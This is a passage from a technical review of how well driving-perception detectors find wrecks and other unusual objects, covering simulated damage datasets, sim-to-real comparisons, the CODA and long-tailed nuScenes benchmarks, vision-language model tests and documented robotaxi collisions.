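| Cars, DeepLabV3+ | 94.3 | 15.4 | 28.2 |
| People, PSPNet | 82.2 | 67.5 | 3.4 |
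| People, DeepLabV3+ | 83.7 | 71.9 | 2.1 |

The accident scenes include clear, rainy and foggy weather. For cars, bad weather alone lowered the scores more than the accident scenes did, so the table is no evidence that overturning a car made it harder to recognise. For people, bad weather alone lowered the scores by 12 to 15 points, while the accident scenes lowered them almost to zero. These networks don't draw boxes, so a poorly fitted box can't explain the drop. They labelled nearly all the pixels of a person on the ground as something else.

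Gong and colleagues attribute this to posture, because everyone in the training images was standing. They retrained the image detectors with flipped and rotated pictures, which raised the score on people from 0.2 to 21.7 for one detector but only to 6 or 7 for the other two. The three detectors' scores on cars rose from 32.4 to 45.5, from 29.0 to 51.2, and from 34.6 to 36.2. This simple change to the training images recovered a good part of the loss in some cases, which suggests that the detectors had learned a usual orientation along with the object.

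The weather hardly affected the laser detectors. PointRCNN scored 81.8 in clear conditions and 81.6 in rain and fog. Laser detection may be robust to weather, but the result could also come from a simulator that lets beams pass through raindrops unhindered. Gong and colleagues did not run the laser detectors on the accident scenes, because these detectors estimate which way a vehicle faces but assume that it stands level. Their boxes therefore cannot fit tightly around a car tilted against a barrier.

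Unfamiliar classes were difficult too. OpenDet, a detector designed to report unknown objects, reached an AP of 55.5 on trucks and buses but 5.3 on the small obstacles. ORE, another such detector, scored close to zero on both and misclassified 284 trucks and buses as a class it had been trained on. A truck labelled "car" is much less of a problem for a planner than a box in the lane that the detector misses.

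### Images from generative models

Newer simulators can also generate sensor data with a learned model instead of tracing light through a 3D scene. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) lists image translation, diffusion models and neural rendering of recorded streets among the methods in use. It stresses that these data are still synthetic, even if the model learned their appearance from real recordings.

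Generated scenes may look more natural than CARLA's, but they pose three problems for a test on wrecks. First, a physics simulator can compute a crushed car's true bounding box from its exact shape, whereas a generated image may have no underlying shape to measure. Second, a fair comparison needs the same scene with the car intact, but a generator used to repair the car may also change the light or traffic, so the comparison would no longer isolate the effect of the damage. Third, realism is hardest to judge for the wrecks themselves, where it matters most, because the ordinary recordings used to train the generator contain few of them.

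### Synthetic damage as training material

*CrashCar101* (Parslov, Riise and Papadopoulos, 2023) provides the best evidence that computer-generated damage resembles real damage. It uses a program that randomly damages 99 three-dimensional car models. To make a dent, the program pushes the surface out of place around a chosen point, with the shift fading smoothly towards the edge. It makes scratches, cracks, shattered glass and broken lamps by changing the material. Unlike CrashD, it does not simulate impacts. The program then places the car against one of 338 real urban backgrounds and renders the image. The dataset has 101,050 images, with every pixel labelled by car part and type of damage.

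The team trained networks on these synthetic images and then on a few real photographs from CarDD, the insurance dataset. With one photograph per class (six in all), these networks scored 6.3 to 17.9 points higher on real damage than networks trained first on general photo collections. The gain was 4.4 to 7.0 points with five photographs per class and marginal with ten. These results held for two quite different network designs.

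So the synthetic dents and cracks carry information about real ones, but how much is less certain because the general collections contain no labelled damage. A network trained on the same rendered cars without damage would have made a stricter comparison, since part of the gain may come from knowing what a door or a headlamp looks like. The task was to outline damage in close-up photographs, so the result doesn't show whether a driving detector would still find the car.

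Testing requires much better synthetic images than training does. A network can learn from crude images as long as some features carry over, and later training on real photographs corrects much of the rest. 3D-VField improved detection on CrashD by training with deformations that no collision would produce. Errors in a test aren't corrected afterwards, so if a simulated wreck is easier to detect than a real one, the test overstates the detector's performance, even if the same wreck would be useful in a training set.

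### The same detector on real and simulated scenes

The direct way to validate a simulator is to copy a real scene into it, run the same detector on both versions and compare the results. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error in simulated tests. A test creates false confidence if it misses failures that occur in reality, and false alarms if it produces failures that don't. Studies with matched scenes have found both kinds.

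In a race-car study, simulated scans were easier for a detector than real ones. Huch, Scalerandi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the LiDAR Sim-to-Real Domain Shift*, recorded autonomous race cars on a track in Las Vegas and replayed the same laps in a simulator with the same car model, positions and type of scanner. PointRCNN trained on the real scans reached an AP of 52.0 on real scans and 62.5 on simulated ones, at an IoU threshold of 0.7. The simulated cars had more points on them and less noise. Training it on the simulated scans instead lowered its AP on real scans to 38.2.

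A detector trained and tested on real scans scored 90.4 within 33 m but only 16.3 beyond 67 m, while one trained and tested in simulation fell only from 99.9 to 89.5. Extending CrashD from 40 m to motorway distances with such a simulator might therefore make wrecks seem far easier to detect than they are.

Some of this gap comes from errors in the real labels. Huch and colleagues derived them from satellite positions that were not synchronised with the scanner, and in one frame the box was about 0.8 m out of place. For a race car 4.88 m long, that error alone lowers the IoU of a perfect prediction to 0.72, barely above the threshold. The match is closer in *LiDARsim*, perhaps because its streets and vehicles come from real scans. The scores below are for a detector trained on real data.

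| *LiDARsim* test of a real-trained detector | IoU 0.5 | IoU 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| AP on real scans | 91.5 | 75.2 |
| AP on simulated scans | 90.2 | 77.9 |
| Vehicles with the same outcome in both | 94.7% | 86.5% |

The last row is the more demanding measure. Manivasagam and colleagues define it as

agreement = (found in both + missed in both) / all labelled vehicles

A detector can have the same average score on two tests but miss different vehicles in each. If it misses 100 of 1,000 vehicles in real scans and an independently chosen 100 of the same vehicles in simulated scans, it would find 810 in both and miss 10 in both, so the results would agree for 82 percent of vehicles by chance alone. An agreement of 94.7 percent is much higher, but it still leaves 53 vehicles with different outcomes, so about 26 of the 100 real misses would not occur in the simulation. When failures are rare, high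 overall agreement can therefore hide a large share of failures that the simulation does not reproduce.

At the stricter threshold, 13.5 percent of vehicles changed outcome, but the AP changed by less than 3 points because the changes in the two directions mostly cancelled out. The simulator replaced each vehicle with a random one of similar size from the library, so some of the disagreement may come from differences in shape. On this evidence, *LiDARsim* estimates average scores fairly well but is less reliable for individual vehicles.

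For cameras, Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues compared five KITTI sequences with Virtual KITTI 2, a copy of them made with a game engine, in *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition*. They used two versions of YOLOv8, an image detector trained on everyday photographs, and a lenient IoU threshold of 0.25. On one busy road, the larger version scored 50 on both the real and the virtual images, but it returned 1,099 false boxes in the real images and 524 in the virtual ones. In a crowded street, it scored 75 on the real images and 63 on the virtual ones.

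Labels again account for part of this. The people who labelled the real images left out many half-hidden cars, so correct boxes around those cars counted as false detections. The game engine labelled every car, including some that are hardly visible, and these counted as missed. The copy also lacked some of the real cars. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) reports similar problems with simulated copies of two roadside laser sites. The simulated objects were smaller than the real ones, the boxes were tighter than those human annotators draw, and there were no walking pedestrians. Anyone who compares only the scores would mistake such differences for a weakness of the detector or of the simulated sensor.

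Matching detections may not be enough either. In *Towards Zero Domain Gap*, Manivasagam, Bârsan and colleagues (2023) ran a whole driving system on paired real and simulated scans and compared the paths it planned. Precision and recall were weak indicators of how far the planned paths differed. Motion blur and multiple reflections of the same beam, which many simulators leave out, had a strong influence. Of the 235 studies on the reality gap that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, only 61 report measures of more than one of sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes.

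### What a control group cancels

Detectors may fail on simulated wrecks partly because the scans look artificial. When Huch and colleagues added 2 cm of random noise to the simulated distances, the simulator-trained PointRCNN improved from 38.2 to 41.6 on real scans, so the detector had been sensitive to how clean its training scans were. Deleting a fifth of the points at random did not help. In *LiDARsim*, random deletion also made almost no difference, but deleting the points that a real scanner would probably lose raised the AP by about 2 points.

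CrashD's control group of repaired cars partly answers this. If the artificial look costs every car 10 points, intact or damaged, the difference between the two stays the same. The control fails if the artificial look affects wrecks more, or less, than intact cars. Statisticians call this an interaction, and its size is

error = (simulated intact − simulated damaged) − (real intact − real damaged)

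Fokkinga and colleagues measured an interaction of this kind, but with darkness instead of damage. They filmed an intersection in Eindhoven under four conditions and rebuilt it in a game engine. The scores are for the larger YOLOv8 model.

| Condition | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 79 | 73 |
| Day, rain | 79 | 72 |
| Night, dry | 76 | 56 |
| Night, rain | 61 | 59 |

By day, the simulated scores are 6 or 7 points too low, an error that a control group would remove. Nightfall lowers the score by 17 points in the simulation but by only 3 in reality. No control within the simulation could reveal that 14-point error. At night, rain lowers the real score by 15 points but raises the simulated score by 3. Someone with only the simulated results would have blamed darkness for a loss that in reality came with rain at night. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, because the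 real scores rest on just 60 images per condition and the simulated traffic was not a copy of the real traffic. The simulation also exaggerates the effect of night for the smaller YOLOv8.

In CrashD, correcting for average car size removed about two-thirds of PointPillars' performance loss on damaged normal cars, so the measured effect of damage depends partly on the dimensions of BeamNG's fictional cars. Materials could matter too. Laser beams mostly pass through an intact window, but shattered glass or a torn-open engine bay may reflect them quite differently, so a simulator that models intact cars accurately could still model these inaccurately.

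The objection also applies to CrashD's most reassuring result, its very low rate of complete misses. Clean scans may make such misses look rarer than they are, and comparison with a control group from the same simulator cannot show whether they do.

Measuring the interaction for damage would require all four terms of the formula. Researchers could scan real wrecks and intact cars of the same models in a yard, rebuild both in the simulator, and run the same detector on all four sets. None of the studies described here did this. Scrapyards have plenty of suitable cars, and scanning parked wrecks avoids the danger of staging crashes in traffic. Even a few dozen cars would show whether CrashD's losses are roughly the right size.

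## Tests on real unusual objects

Recordings of real unusual objects avoid the doubts about simulated ones, but they have no control group, because researchers can't repair an overturned lorry and scan it again in the same place. Researchers also have to find the objects first, and how they search affects detectors' later scores.

The most comprehensive example is CODA, which Li and colleagues assembled in 2022 from existing recordings. It has 1,500 scenes with 5,937 labelled objects in 34 classes. Of these scenes, 309 come from KITTI, 134 from nuScenes, and 1,057 from ONCE, a collection of about a million scenes from several Chinese cities.

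To be included in CODA, an object had to block a possible path of the recording car, or be about to. It also had to fall outside six common classes (pedestrians, cyclists, cars, trucks, trams and tricycles) or be an unusual member of one of them. More than 90 percent of the objects fall outside the six classes, and most of the dataset is traffic equipment such as cones and barriers. There are far fewer dogs and pushchairs. The closest thing in CODA to a wreck is an unusual member of a common class, and there are fewer than 600 of these, including pedestrians and cyclists.

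### Searching a million scenes

ONCE is too large to search by hand, so Li and colleagues wrote a program to propose candidates. It needs a laser scan and a camera image of each scene, but no labels.

1. The program removes the laser points that lie on the ground.
2. It groups the remaining points into separate objects.
3. It projects each group onto the camera image and draws a box around it, leaving out groups that are very small or more than 50 m away.
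4. A network that labels every pixel of a street image marks the background, such as buildings, fences and trees. The program discards a box if too much of it, about 45 percent, is background.
5. An image detector, Cascade R-CNN, looks for ordinary road users. It had learned from millions of private scenes similar to ONCE. The program discards any candidate that overlaps one of its detections with an IoU above 0.25.
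6. People go through the scenes that still have a candidate. They throw out those without a valid object, correct the boxes, add objects that the program missed and assign the classes. Two other annotators check each person's work.

The grouping in the second step relies on simple geometry. Take two neighbouring laser beams, separated by an angle α, that hit something at distances d₁ (the longer) and d₂. The program computes the angle between the longer beam and the line that joins the two points:

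θ = arctan( d₂ sin α / (d₁ − d₂ cos α) )

A large θ means that the surface runs roughly across the beams, so both points probably lie on one object. With beams 0.2 degrees apart and hits at 20.0 and 20.2 m, θ is 19 degrees. If the second hit is at 23 m, θ is only 1.3 degrees, and the points probably belong to different objects. CODA used a threshold of 8 degrees, which at this distance separates surfaces more than about half a metre apart. The rule doesn't depend on what a car looks like, but it would tend to merge a wreck with the barrier it rests against.

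The first five steps discarded about 90 percent of ONCE. People then cut the remaining 100,000 or so scenes to 1,057, about 0.1 percent of the original million. That share is better read as a minimum, although Li and colleagues take it as a sign of how rare such objects are. Nobody looked at the other 900,000 scenes, so the collection could not include an overturned lorry 60 m away, or one that the pixel network misclassified as a wall.

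KITTI and nuScenes are much smaller, and their annotators had already marked uncommon objects. The team started from those labels and skipped the program.

### What the detectors found

The team took image detectors trained on SODA10M, BDD100K or Waymo Open and tested them on CODA without further adjustment. The main score is average recall (AR). In the "all objects" column below, a box counts regardless of the class the detector assigns to it. The last column leaves out the common classes, and a dash means that the detector can output only those classes.

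| Detector and training data | AR on its own dataset | AR on CODA, all objects | Common classes, AR | Common classes, recall at IoU 0.5 | Other classes, AR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet, BDD100K | 40.4 | 12.8 | 27.5 | 58.1 | 9.7 |
| Cascade R-CNN, BDD100K | 41.4 | 10.4 | 25.7 | 48.4 | 6.9 |
| RetinaNet, SODA10M | 50.7 | 11.9 | 28.7 | 58.9 | – |
| Cascade R-CNN, SODA10M | 51.6 | 8.3 | 27.2 | 47.0 | – |
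| ORE, SODA10M | 59.7 | 8.3 | 18.5 | 35.5 | 3.4 |
| Sparse R-CNN, Waymo Open | 49.8 | 10.1 | 29.5 | 51.8 | 7.6 |
| Cascade R-CNN, Waymo Open | 48.1 | 6.6 | 18.9 | 32.6 | 5.3 |

The best average recall (AR) on all objects was 12.8. Cascade R-CNN scored 51.6 on SODA10M and 8.3 on CODA. These two scores measure rather different things, because the SODA10M score covers every labelled road user in an ordinary test set, while the CODA score covers only objects that people picked out as difficult.

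The same RetinaNet matched 23.2 percent of the objects at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and 11.9 percent at 0.75, so its AR of 12.8 isn't the percentage of objects it found. Its AR was 21.0 on objects that cover more than about 96 by 96 pixels and 4.1 on the smallest. The low score on small objects matters less when the car is approaching them, because they will appear larger a second later.

On the common classes, the conventional detectors trained on SODA10M or BDD100K found between 47 and 63 percent of the objects at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Deformable DETR had the best result, but it fell from 63.0 percent at 0.5 to 22.3 percent at 0.75, so the detector put loose boxes around most of the objects it found. Poorly fitted boxes also caused nearly all the failures on CrashD. But PointPillars had a box with an IoU of at least 0.5 on about 98 percent of CrashD's wrecks, while Deformable DETR had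 no such box on more than a third of the odd pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles here.

CODA has no published count at an IoU of 0.1, the usual threshold for a complete miss. The nearest evidence is a test on the 399 objects from KITTI, in which Li and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.3. Recall for Faster R-CNN, an older relative of Cascade R-CNN, rose from 6.7 to 26.4 percent on medium-sized objects and from 8.3 to 28.8 percent on large ones. So a fair number of the objects counted as undetected at the stricter threshold do have a box partly covering them, though it may belong to a neighbouring car. More than 70 percent of the objects in each size group have no box that meets even the lower threshold. Most of the failures in this subset therefore look like complete misses or close to it.

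### Objects that a detector has no name for

The class lists explain much of the low score. SODA10M has no label for traffic cones, so a detector trained on it learned to treat them as background. The scoring is lenient about names, so a detector that calls an excavator a truck still gets credit. The common classes make up less than a tenth of the objects, so they can account for only about 3 of the 8.3 points scored by the Cascade R-CNN trained on SODA10M. The rest must come from unfamiliar objects that the detector boxed but misnamed.

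BDD100K's annotators labelled more kinds of object, including traffic lights and signs, and detectors trained on it generally did better on CODA. This is some evidence that a longer class list helps with objects not on it, although the datasets differ in many other ways.

ORE is an open-world detector, which means it can report a box as "unknown". To decide, it computes a number called an energy and compares it with the values typical of known and unknown objects. On the classes outside the common six, ORE had an AR of 3.4 and found 7.6 percent of the objects at the 0.5 threshold. RetinaNet trained on BDD100K, which has no "unknown" output, had an AR of 9.7 and found 17.7 percent. On the common classes, ORE also did worse than the ordinary detectors trained on SODA10M.

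Even the 3.4 may overstate ORE's performance. According to the main text of the CODA paper, ORE used SODA10M's validation images to fit the energies, but an appendix adds "the whole CODA". If the appendix is right, ORE was fitted partly on the objects it was then tested on.

Showing a detector one example of each class did not help much either. The better of two methods designed to learn from very few examples reached an AR of 4.5 when class names were ignored.

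All these detectors date from 2022 or earlier. Image detectors have improved a good deal since then, so a current one might well exceed 12.8.

### How the selection lowers the scores

The fifth step of the search removed candidates that a strong detector had already found. Suppose the recordings contained 1,000 excavators and this detector had boxed 900 of them as trucks. Only the other 100 could have remained candidates. A second detector that found the same 900 and 15 of the remaining 100 would have a recall of 91.5 percent across the recordings and 15 percent in the test. A CODA score therefore describes performance on hard objects and can't be used as a failure rate in traffic.

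The published numbers give a rough idea of the size of this effect. RetinaNet trained on BDD100K had an AR of 12.8 on all of CODA and 10.2 on the ONCE part. Since recall is a share of objects, its AR on the 1,524 objects from KITTI and nuScenes, which did not go through the program, follows by subtraction:

(12.8 × 5,937 − 10.2 × 4,413) / 1,524 = 20.3

The AR on the unfiltered part is thus about twice as high. The same calculation for the Cascade R-CNN trained on SODA10M gives 16.1 against 5.6. The filter can't account for all of the difference, because the ONCE part comes from other countries and contains other kinds of objects.

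The filter seems to have worked mainly on scenes and less on single objects. The program proposes only 1,522 boxes on the 1,057 final scenes, but those scenes contain 4,413 labelled objects. People must have added about two-thirds of the objects by hand, and the fifth step never applied to those. A row of cones next to one strange vehicle would have entered CODA this way.

### Rare classes in ordinary recordings

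Instead of searching for odd objects, researchers can score every class labelled in an ordinary dataset. Peri, Dave and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection*, did this with nuScenes, whose official benchmark leaves out or merges its rarest classes. They retrained 3D detectors on 18 classes and grouped the classes by number of labelled boxes into common (more than 50,000), medium (5,000 to 50,000) and rare (fewer than 5,000). The rare group includes emergency vehicles, debris, pushchairs, children and police officers. They kept the nuScenes matching rule, so a predicted box of the wrong size can still count as correct.

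*Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (Ma, Peri and colleagues, 2023) extended the work, and its revised version includes detectors from 2026. The table shows the mean AP for each group.

| Detector | Sensors | Common | Medium | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer (2022) | Cameras | 52.3 | 31.6 | 1.4 |
| CenterPoint (2021) | LiDAR | 76.4 | 43.1 | 3.5 |
| CMT (2023) | Both | 79.9 | 53.0 | 4.8 |
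| CCF (2026) | Both | 79.8 | 56.2 | 9.2 |
| FOMO-3D (2025) | Both | 79.9 | 59.6 | 27.6 |
| Late fusion of CenterPoint and Co-DINO | Both | 80.7 | 64.0 | 29.2 |

CMT, CCF and FOMO-3D are practically equal on common classes, but their scores on rare classes range from 4.8 to 27.6. Newer designs have not closed the gap by themselves, since CCF, the most recent, scores only 9.2 on rare classes.

Some per-class scores fill gaps in the official benchmark. Late fusion reaches an AP of 28.0 on emergency vehicles, compared with 6.9 for CMT and 0.2 for BEVFormer. It reaches 40.0 on construction vehicles, where PointPillars once scored 4.1. Its lowest score is 11.4, on debris.

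Traffic cones score 82.3. Objects like these make up much of CODA, where detectors found few objects of any kind, cones included. The two tests use different sensors and scoring rules, so the numbers aren't comparable, but cones are evidently not hard to recognise for a detector that has a label for them and plenty of examples.

The number of examples seems to matter more than how unbalanced a dataset is. In nuScenes, the most common of the 18 classes has 1,670 times as many boxes as the rarest, and in Argoverse 2 the ratio is 2,500. Yet CenterPoint scored 30.2 on the rare classes of Argoverse 2 and only 3.5 on those of nuScenes. Ma and colleagues attribute this to Argoverse 2 having more examples per class. When they added outside images to their own method's training data, its score on rare nuScenes classes also rose, from 16.9 to 23.5.

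### Found under the wrong name

On rare classes, laser detectors usually place their boxes well but confuse objects of similar shape, while camera detectors recognise objects better but tend to misjudge their distance. Peri and colleagues combined the two by keeping a laser detection only if a camera detection lay within a set distance of it. On pushchairs, the laser detector CenterPoint had an AP of 0.1 in its original form, 8.7 after two changes to the network and its training, and 31.6 after this filtering removed false detections.

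The later method projects the laser boxes onto the camera image and matches them there with the boxes of Co-DINO, a 2D image detector. If the two sensors disagree about the class, the object keeps its laser box and takes the class and confidence of the camera detection. If they agree, the method combines the two confidences for class c:

p(c | camera, laser) ∝ p(c | camera) × p(c | laser) / p(c)

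Here p(c) is a weight for each class, which Ma and colleagues tuned on validation data.

When they also ran the method with the true 2D boxes in place of Co-DINO's, the AP on rare classes rose from 29.2 to 73.6. The laser boxes were the same in both runs, so CenterPoint must already have placed a box near roughly three-quarters of the rare objects. It lacked the right names for them and a way to rank these boxes above false ones. The test works much like the size correction for American cars, and it is the best evidence in this section on why a score is low.

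The image detectors tested on CODA drew no box around most of the unusual objects, whereas the laser detector tested on nuScenes found most of the rare ones. The sensors could explain this difference, but so could the training, because the nuScenes detectors had trained on examples of every class in the test. Nobody has yet run an experiment that separates these two explanations.

Both papers also include a more forgiving score, meant to give partial credit when a detector mistakes a child for an adult. As defined, the score for the class "child" ignores any "child" detection that falls on an adult instead of counting it as false, but a real child labeled only as "adult" still counts as undetected. CenterPoint's AP on children stays at 0.1 even in the most forgiving version, and we can't tell from this whether it missed the children or labeled them as adults. The confusion tables suggest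 it labeled them as adults, since children, like most rare classes, are most often confused with the dominant class of their group, but these tables leave out objects that the detector missed altogether.

Late fusion can cause errors that an average score hides. It deletes any camera detection that has no laser match, and Ma and colleagues show heavily hidden cars that were lost this way. It also multiplies the confidence of a laser detection without a camera match by 0.4. If the laser detects a crushed car with a confidence of 0.5 and the camera doesn't, the result is 0.2, which a planner might ignore. Lowering the confidence helps on nuScenes because most unmatched laser boxes there are false, but it could go wrong with objects that the camera detector wasn't trained on.

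Distance also remains a problem. Beyond 30 m, AP falls from 37.0 to 1.5 on children and from 18.7 to zero on police officers. A car at 50 km/h covers 30 m in a little over two seconds.

### Odd members of familiar classes

CODA and the long-tailed tests provide little evidence about vehicles of a common class with an unusual shape. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, give a car with a large bullbar as an example, but note that most research on detecting unfamiliar objects focuses on unseen classes.

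The long-tailed benchmarks also have this bias because of their labels. nuScenes labels a crushed saloon as a "car", so it averages the result with those for tens of thousands of intact cars. CODA scores unusual members of common classes separately, but it groups all vehicles together and gives no figure for damaged ones.

*Detecting What Matters* (Taha, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports that no dataset with both camera and laser data exists specifically for testing how 3D detectors handle unfamiliar objects. Researchers instead insert artificial objects into real scans, or withhold a rare class during training and treat it as unknown in the test. The objects in a withheld class are real, but someone had to know what they were in advance to label them.

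### Models that work with language

An open-vocabulary detector takes class names as text, so a user can ask for "excavator" without retraining it. Ma and colleagues tried one such detector, GroundingDINO, as the camera half of their method. It reached 26.0 on the rare classes of nuScenes, slightly below the 29.2 of Co-DINO, which detects a fixed list of classes. The comparison is little evidence of how well GroundingDINO handles new names, because it had been trained on the nuScenes classes like the others. Even with an open vocabulary, somebody has to think of the word before the car encounters the object, and "debris" covers such a variety of shapes that the word may not help much.

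Vision-language models go a step further and answer questions about an image in ordinary sentences. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models on Self-driving Corner Cases*, turned an enlarged CODA into a test for them, called CODA-LM. It contains 9,768 scenes, of which 500 form the test set, and has three tasks:

- General perception: describe everything in the scene that affects driving, and explain why.
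- Regional perception: describe the object inside a red rectangle, and explain why it matters.
- Driving suggestions: advise the driver what to do.

GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, drafted the reference answers, and people corrected them. A text-only version of GPT-4 then scored each model's answer against the reference from 1 to 10, and people checked the scores. The team had first tried GPT-4V as the judge, but it agreed with human judges only about 70 percent of the time.

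| Model | General perception | Regional perception | Driving suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 57.5 | 56.3 | 63.3 |
| Gemini-Pro | 25.2 | 51.4 | 27.4 |
| CODA-VLM | 55.0 | 77.7 | 58.1 |

The scores are out of 100. CODA-VLM is the team's own model, a small open one trained further on CODA-LM's other 9,268 scenes. After three hours of this training on eight processors, it beat GPT-4V by 21 points on regional perception. But its training data included thousands of objects chosen and described in the same way as those in the test, so part of its advantage may come from familiarity with the format.

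The regional perception task, which looks the most relevant to odd vehicles, marks the object's position with a red rectangle, so a model can score well by describing an excavator it would never have noticed without help. General perception is closer to detection because the model has to mention the object unprompted, although it doesn't have to locate it precisely. While preparing the references, Chen and colleagues noticed that GPT-4V, when asked in plain text, concentrated on the most prominent objects and overlooked minor obstacles. They got fuller answers by making it fill in a form with one heading per category.

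The scoring also deducts marks when a model mentions anything missing from the reference. This discourages invented objects, but a model would also lose marks for naming a real obstacle that both GPT-4V and the human checkers missed. GPT-4V may have a small advantage here because the references started from its own descriptions.

Much stronger models have replaced all of these since 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The test's design has lasted longer. *RAC3* (2024), a method that gives a vision-language model retrieved examples to help with such scenes, uses the same tasks and the same division of the images. A better score on CODA-LM would show that a model understands an odd object in a photograph, but not that it can locate the object to within half a metre, or do so fast enough for the car to brake.

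### Whether "some obstacle" would be enough

When there is a wreck in its lane, a car needs to detect that something solid is there and estimate how much room it takes up, but the object's class hardly matters. This suggests using a separate channel to report any obstacle without classifying it, and leaving ordinary traffic to the usual detector.

The class matters more for objects that may move. A prediction module predicts different motion for a child than for a litter bin of the same height, and a car has to give way to an ambulance but not to a van. Peri and colleagues discuss the pushchair as a borderline case. An adult is usually pushing it, so detecting the adult might be enough for safe driving, except when the pushchair is standing alone.

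Dropping the class from an image detector is not enough to produce such a channel. Faster R-CNN works in two stages, and the first proposes regions that may contain an object of any kind. Trained on SODA10M, this first stage had an AR of 8.1 on CODA with 1,000 boxes per image, and 3.1 when Li and colleagues allowed only ten. RetinaNet reached 11.9 with an average of 86 boxes. The first stage of Faster R-CNN doesn't classify its boxes, but it still learned what an object is from the labelled ones and learned to ignore the rest.

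The team's own search program, which uses laser geometry, worked better as a detector. They tested it on the 399 objects from KITTI, which had been selected without it. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, it found 44.9 percent of the large objects and 23.8 percent of the medium-sized ones, compared with 8.3 and 6.7 percent for Faster R-CNN. Two anomaly detection methods found about 18 and 22 percent of the large objects. The program has an advantage over the other methods because it uses the laser scan as well as the image. Its boxes, drawn around groups of laser points, also cover only the visible side of an object, though that is the side the car would hit first.

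Trained laser detectors can also find a high share of objects. CenterPoint's average recall in nuScenes was 89.3 when Ma and colleagues ignored class labels. Common objects probably dominate that figure, but the experiment with true 2D boxes suggests that recall on rare objects is not much lower.

The search program raises many false alarms. In ONCE, it flagged about one scene in ten, and people found a valid object in only about one in a hundred of those. A car that makes ten scans a second would have one flagged every second on average, nearly always without cause. These figures overstate the problem in some respects, because many of the rejected candidates must have been real things beside the road that blocked nobody's path, and a tracker would remove those that appeared in a single scan. Li and colleagues also set the thresholds to help people search, not to trigger brakes. Stricter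 thresholds would flag fewer scenes but, as they note, would also miss more real objects.

CODA can't be used to measure how many detections are false, because its annotators labelled only the difficult objects. The exhaustive labels of nuScenes would allow a better estimate, but neither of the long-tailed studies reports precision with the classes removed. Both do note that laser detectors produce many confident false detections, so their methods rely on the camera to filter them out.

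Taha and colleagues propose replacing the class with a different label. Their detector calls an object harmful if it lies inside a zone ahead of the car and harmless if it lies outside, whatever it is. The zone bends with the steering angle, and its length in metres grows with speed:

length = 2 × speed in m/s + a minimum safe distance

The detector was trained on scenes from the CARLA simulator and tested on kinds of object left out of the training. It reportedly found and labeled these objects successfully. The label removes many irrelevant alarms, because an object beside the road no longer calls for a reaction. But the network still has to detect an object before it can label it, and a test in CARLA has the weaknesses of any simulated test.

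The zone is also a crude measure of harm, as they acknowledge by calling it a first step. The rule counts an empty plastic bag in the lane as harmful but not a child about to run off the pavement. At 120 km/h the zone is 67 m long plus the minimum distance, while a car braking at 8 m/s² needs 69 m to stop after the brakes engage. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed and the zone only in proportion to it, so the zone is longest relative to braking distance in slow traffic and shortest on a motorway, where a stationary wreck is most dangerous.

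## Failures recorded on public roads

The tests described so far score the bounding boxes a detector produces. The public record of failures in traffic consists of collisions, citations and recalls, and almost never includes that output. Readers therefore have to rely on a company's or investigator's later account to learn whether a car hit an unusual vehicle because its detector missed it. In the best-documented cases, the companies attributed the failure to a step after detection, either the prediction of how the vehicle would move or the decision to drive on.

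| Vehicle encountered | What the car perceived | Explanation on record | Stage that failed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickup towed at an angle, Phoenix, December 2023 (Waymo) | The pickup, by implication | Wrong prediction of its motion | Prediction | Software update, then a recall |
| Articulated bus, San Francisco, March 2023 (Cruise) | Both sections, then only the rear one | Software assumed that the hidden front was still moving | Prediction, perhaps also tracking | Software update, then a recall |
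| 16 emergency and road-maintenance vehicles, 2018–2022 (Tesla) | An obstacle, in most cases just before impact | Inattentive drivers and weak safeguards against inattention | Not stated | Recall of December 2023 |
| Overturned lorry, Fontana, May 2021 (Tesla) | Not published | Disputed | Not stated | Same recall |
| Crashed pickup near Los Angeles, 2021 (Tesla) | One camera registered it, another did not | No official explanation | Probably detection | Same recall |
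| School bus, Austin, January 2026 (Waymo) | A possible school bus | A remote worker's wrong answer; cause still under investigation | Not detection, on the preliminary findings | Still open |

### A pickup towed at an angle

On 11 December 2023, two Waymo robotaxis hit the same towed pickup in Phoenix. The fullest account is Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle-safety regulator. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle. The truck was driving straight on in a lane meant for turning, and the pickup stuck out into the lane to the right. The first robotaxi came up from behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck drove on, and the second robotaxi hit the pickup several minutes later. Both collisions were at low relative speed and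 injured nobody.

Waymo says its software may have wrongly predicted where the pickup would go. A pickup towed backwards rolls on its front wheels, which steer. If these are turned to one side, the pickup stays at an angle to the tow truck instead of following directly behind it. Waymo (2024) called this a "persistent orientation mismatch" in a public statement.

Such a mismatch could cause a collision even if the detector's box is perfect. A vehicle's heading is normally a good guide to where it will go next, but suppose the pickup points 20 degrees away from its direction of travel and moves at 10 m/s. A prediction module that extrapolates along the heading will place the pickup 6.8 m to the side after two seconds, about two lanes away, when it is still in the car's path. Nothing in that prediction would make the planner brake. Waymo published neither the angle nor the rule its software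 used, so this is only one way the error could have arisen.

According to Waymo, the failure was in prediction. The software must have detected the object in some form to predict its motion, so a complete miss is unlikely. But a box with the wrong heading would lead to the same wrong prediction, and Waymo released no boxes or tracks that would rule this out. Waymo also didn't report the cause of the defect on the recall form, which has a field for it. A perception error is plausible, since a towed pickup was among the vehicles that Cylinder3D mislabelled in the 2023 point-labelling study.

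Two cars with the same software made the same mistake and hit the same object minutes apart, so the cause was not a chance error in a single scan. In a fleet of several hundred identical cars, no car provides an independent check on an object that the software handles badly.

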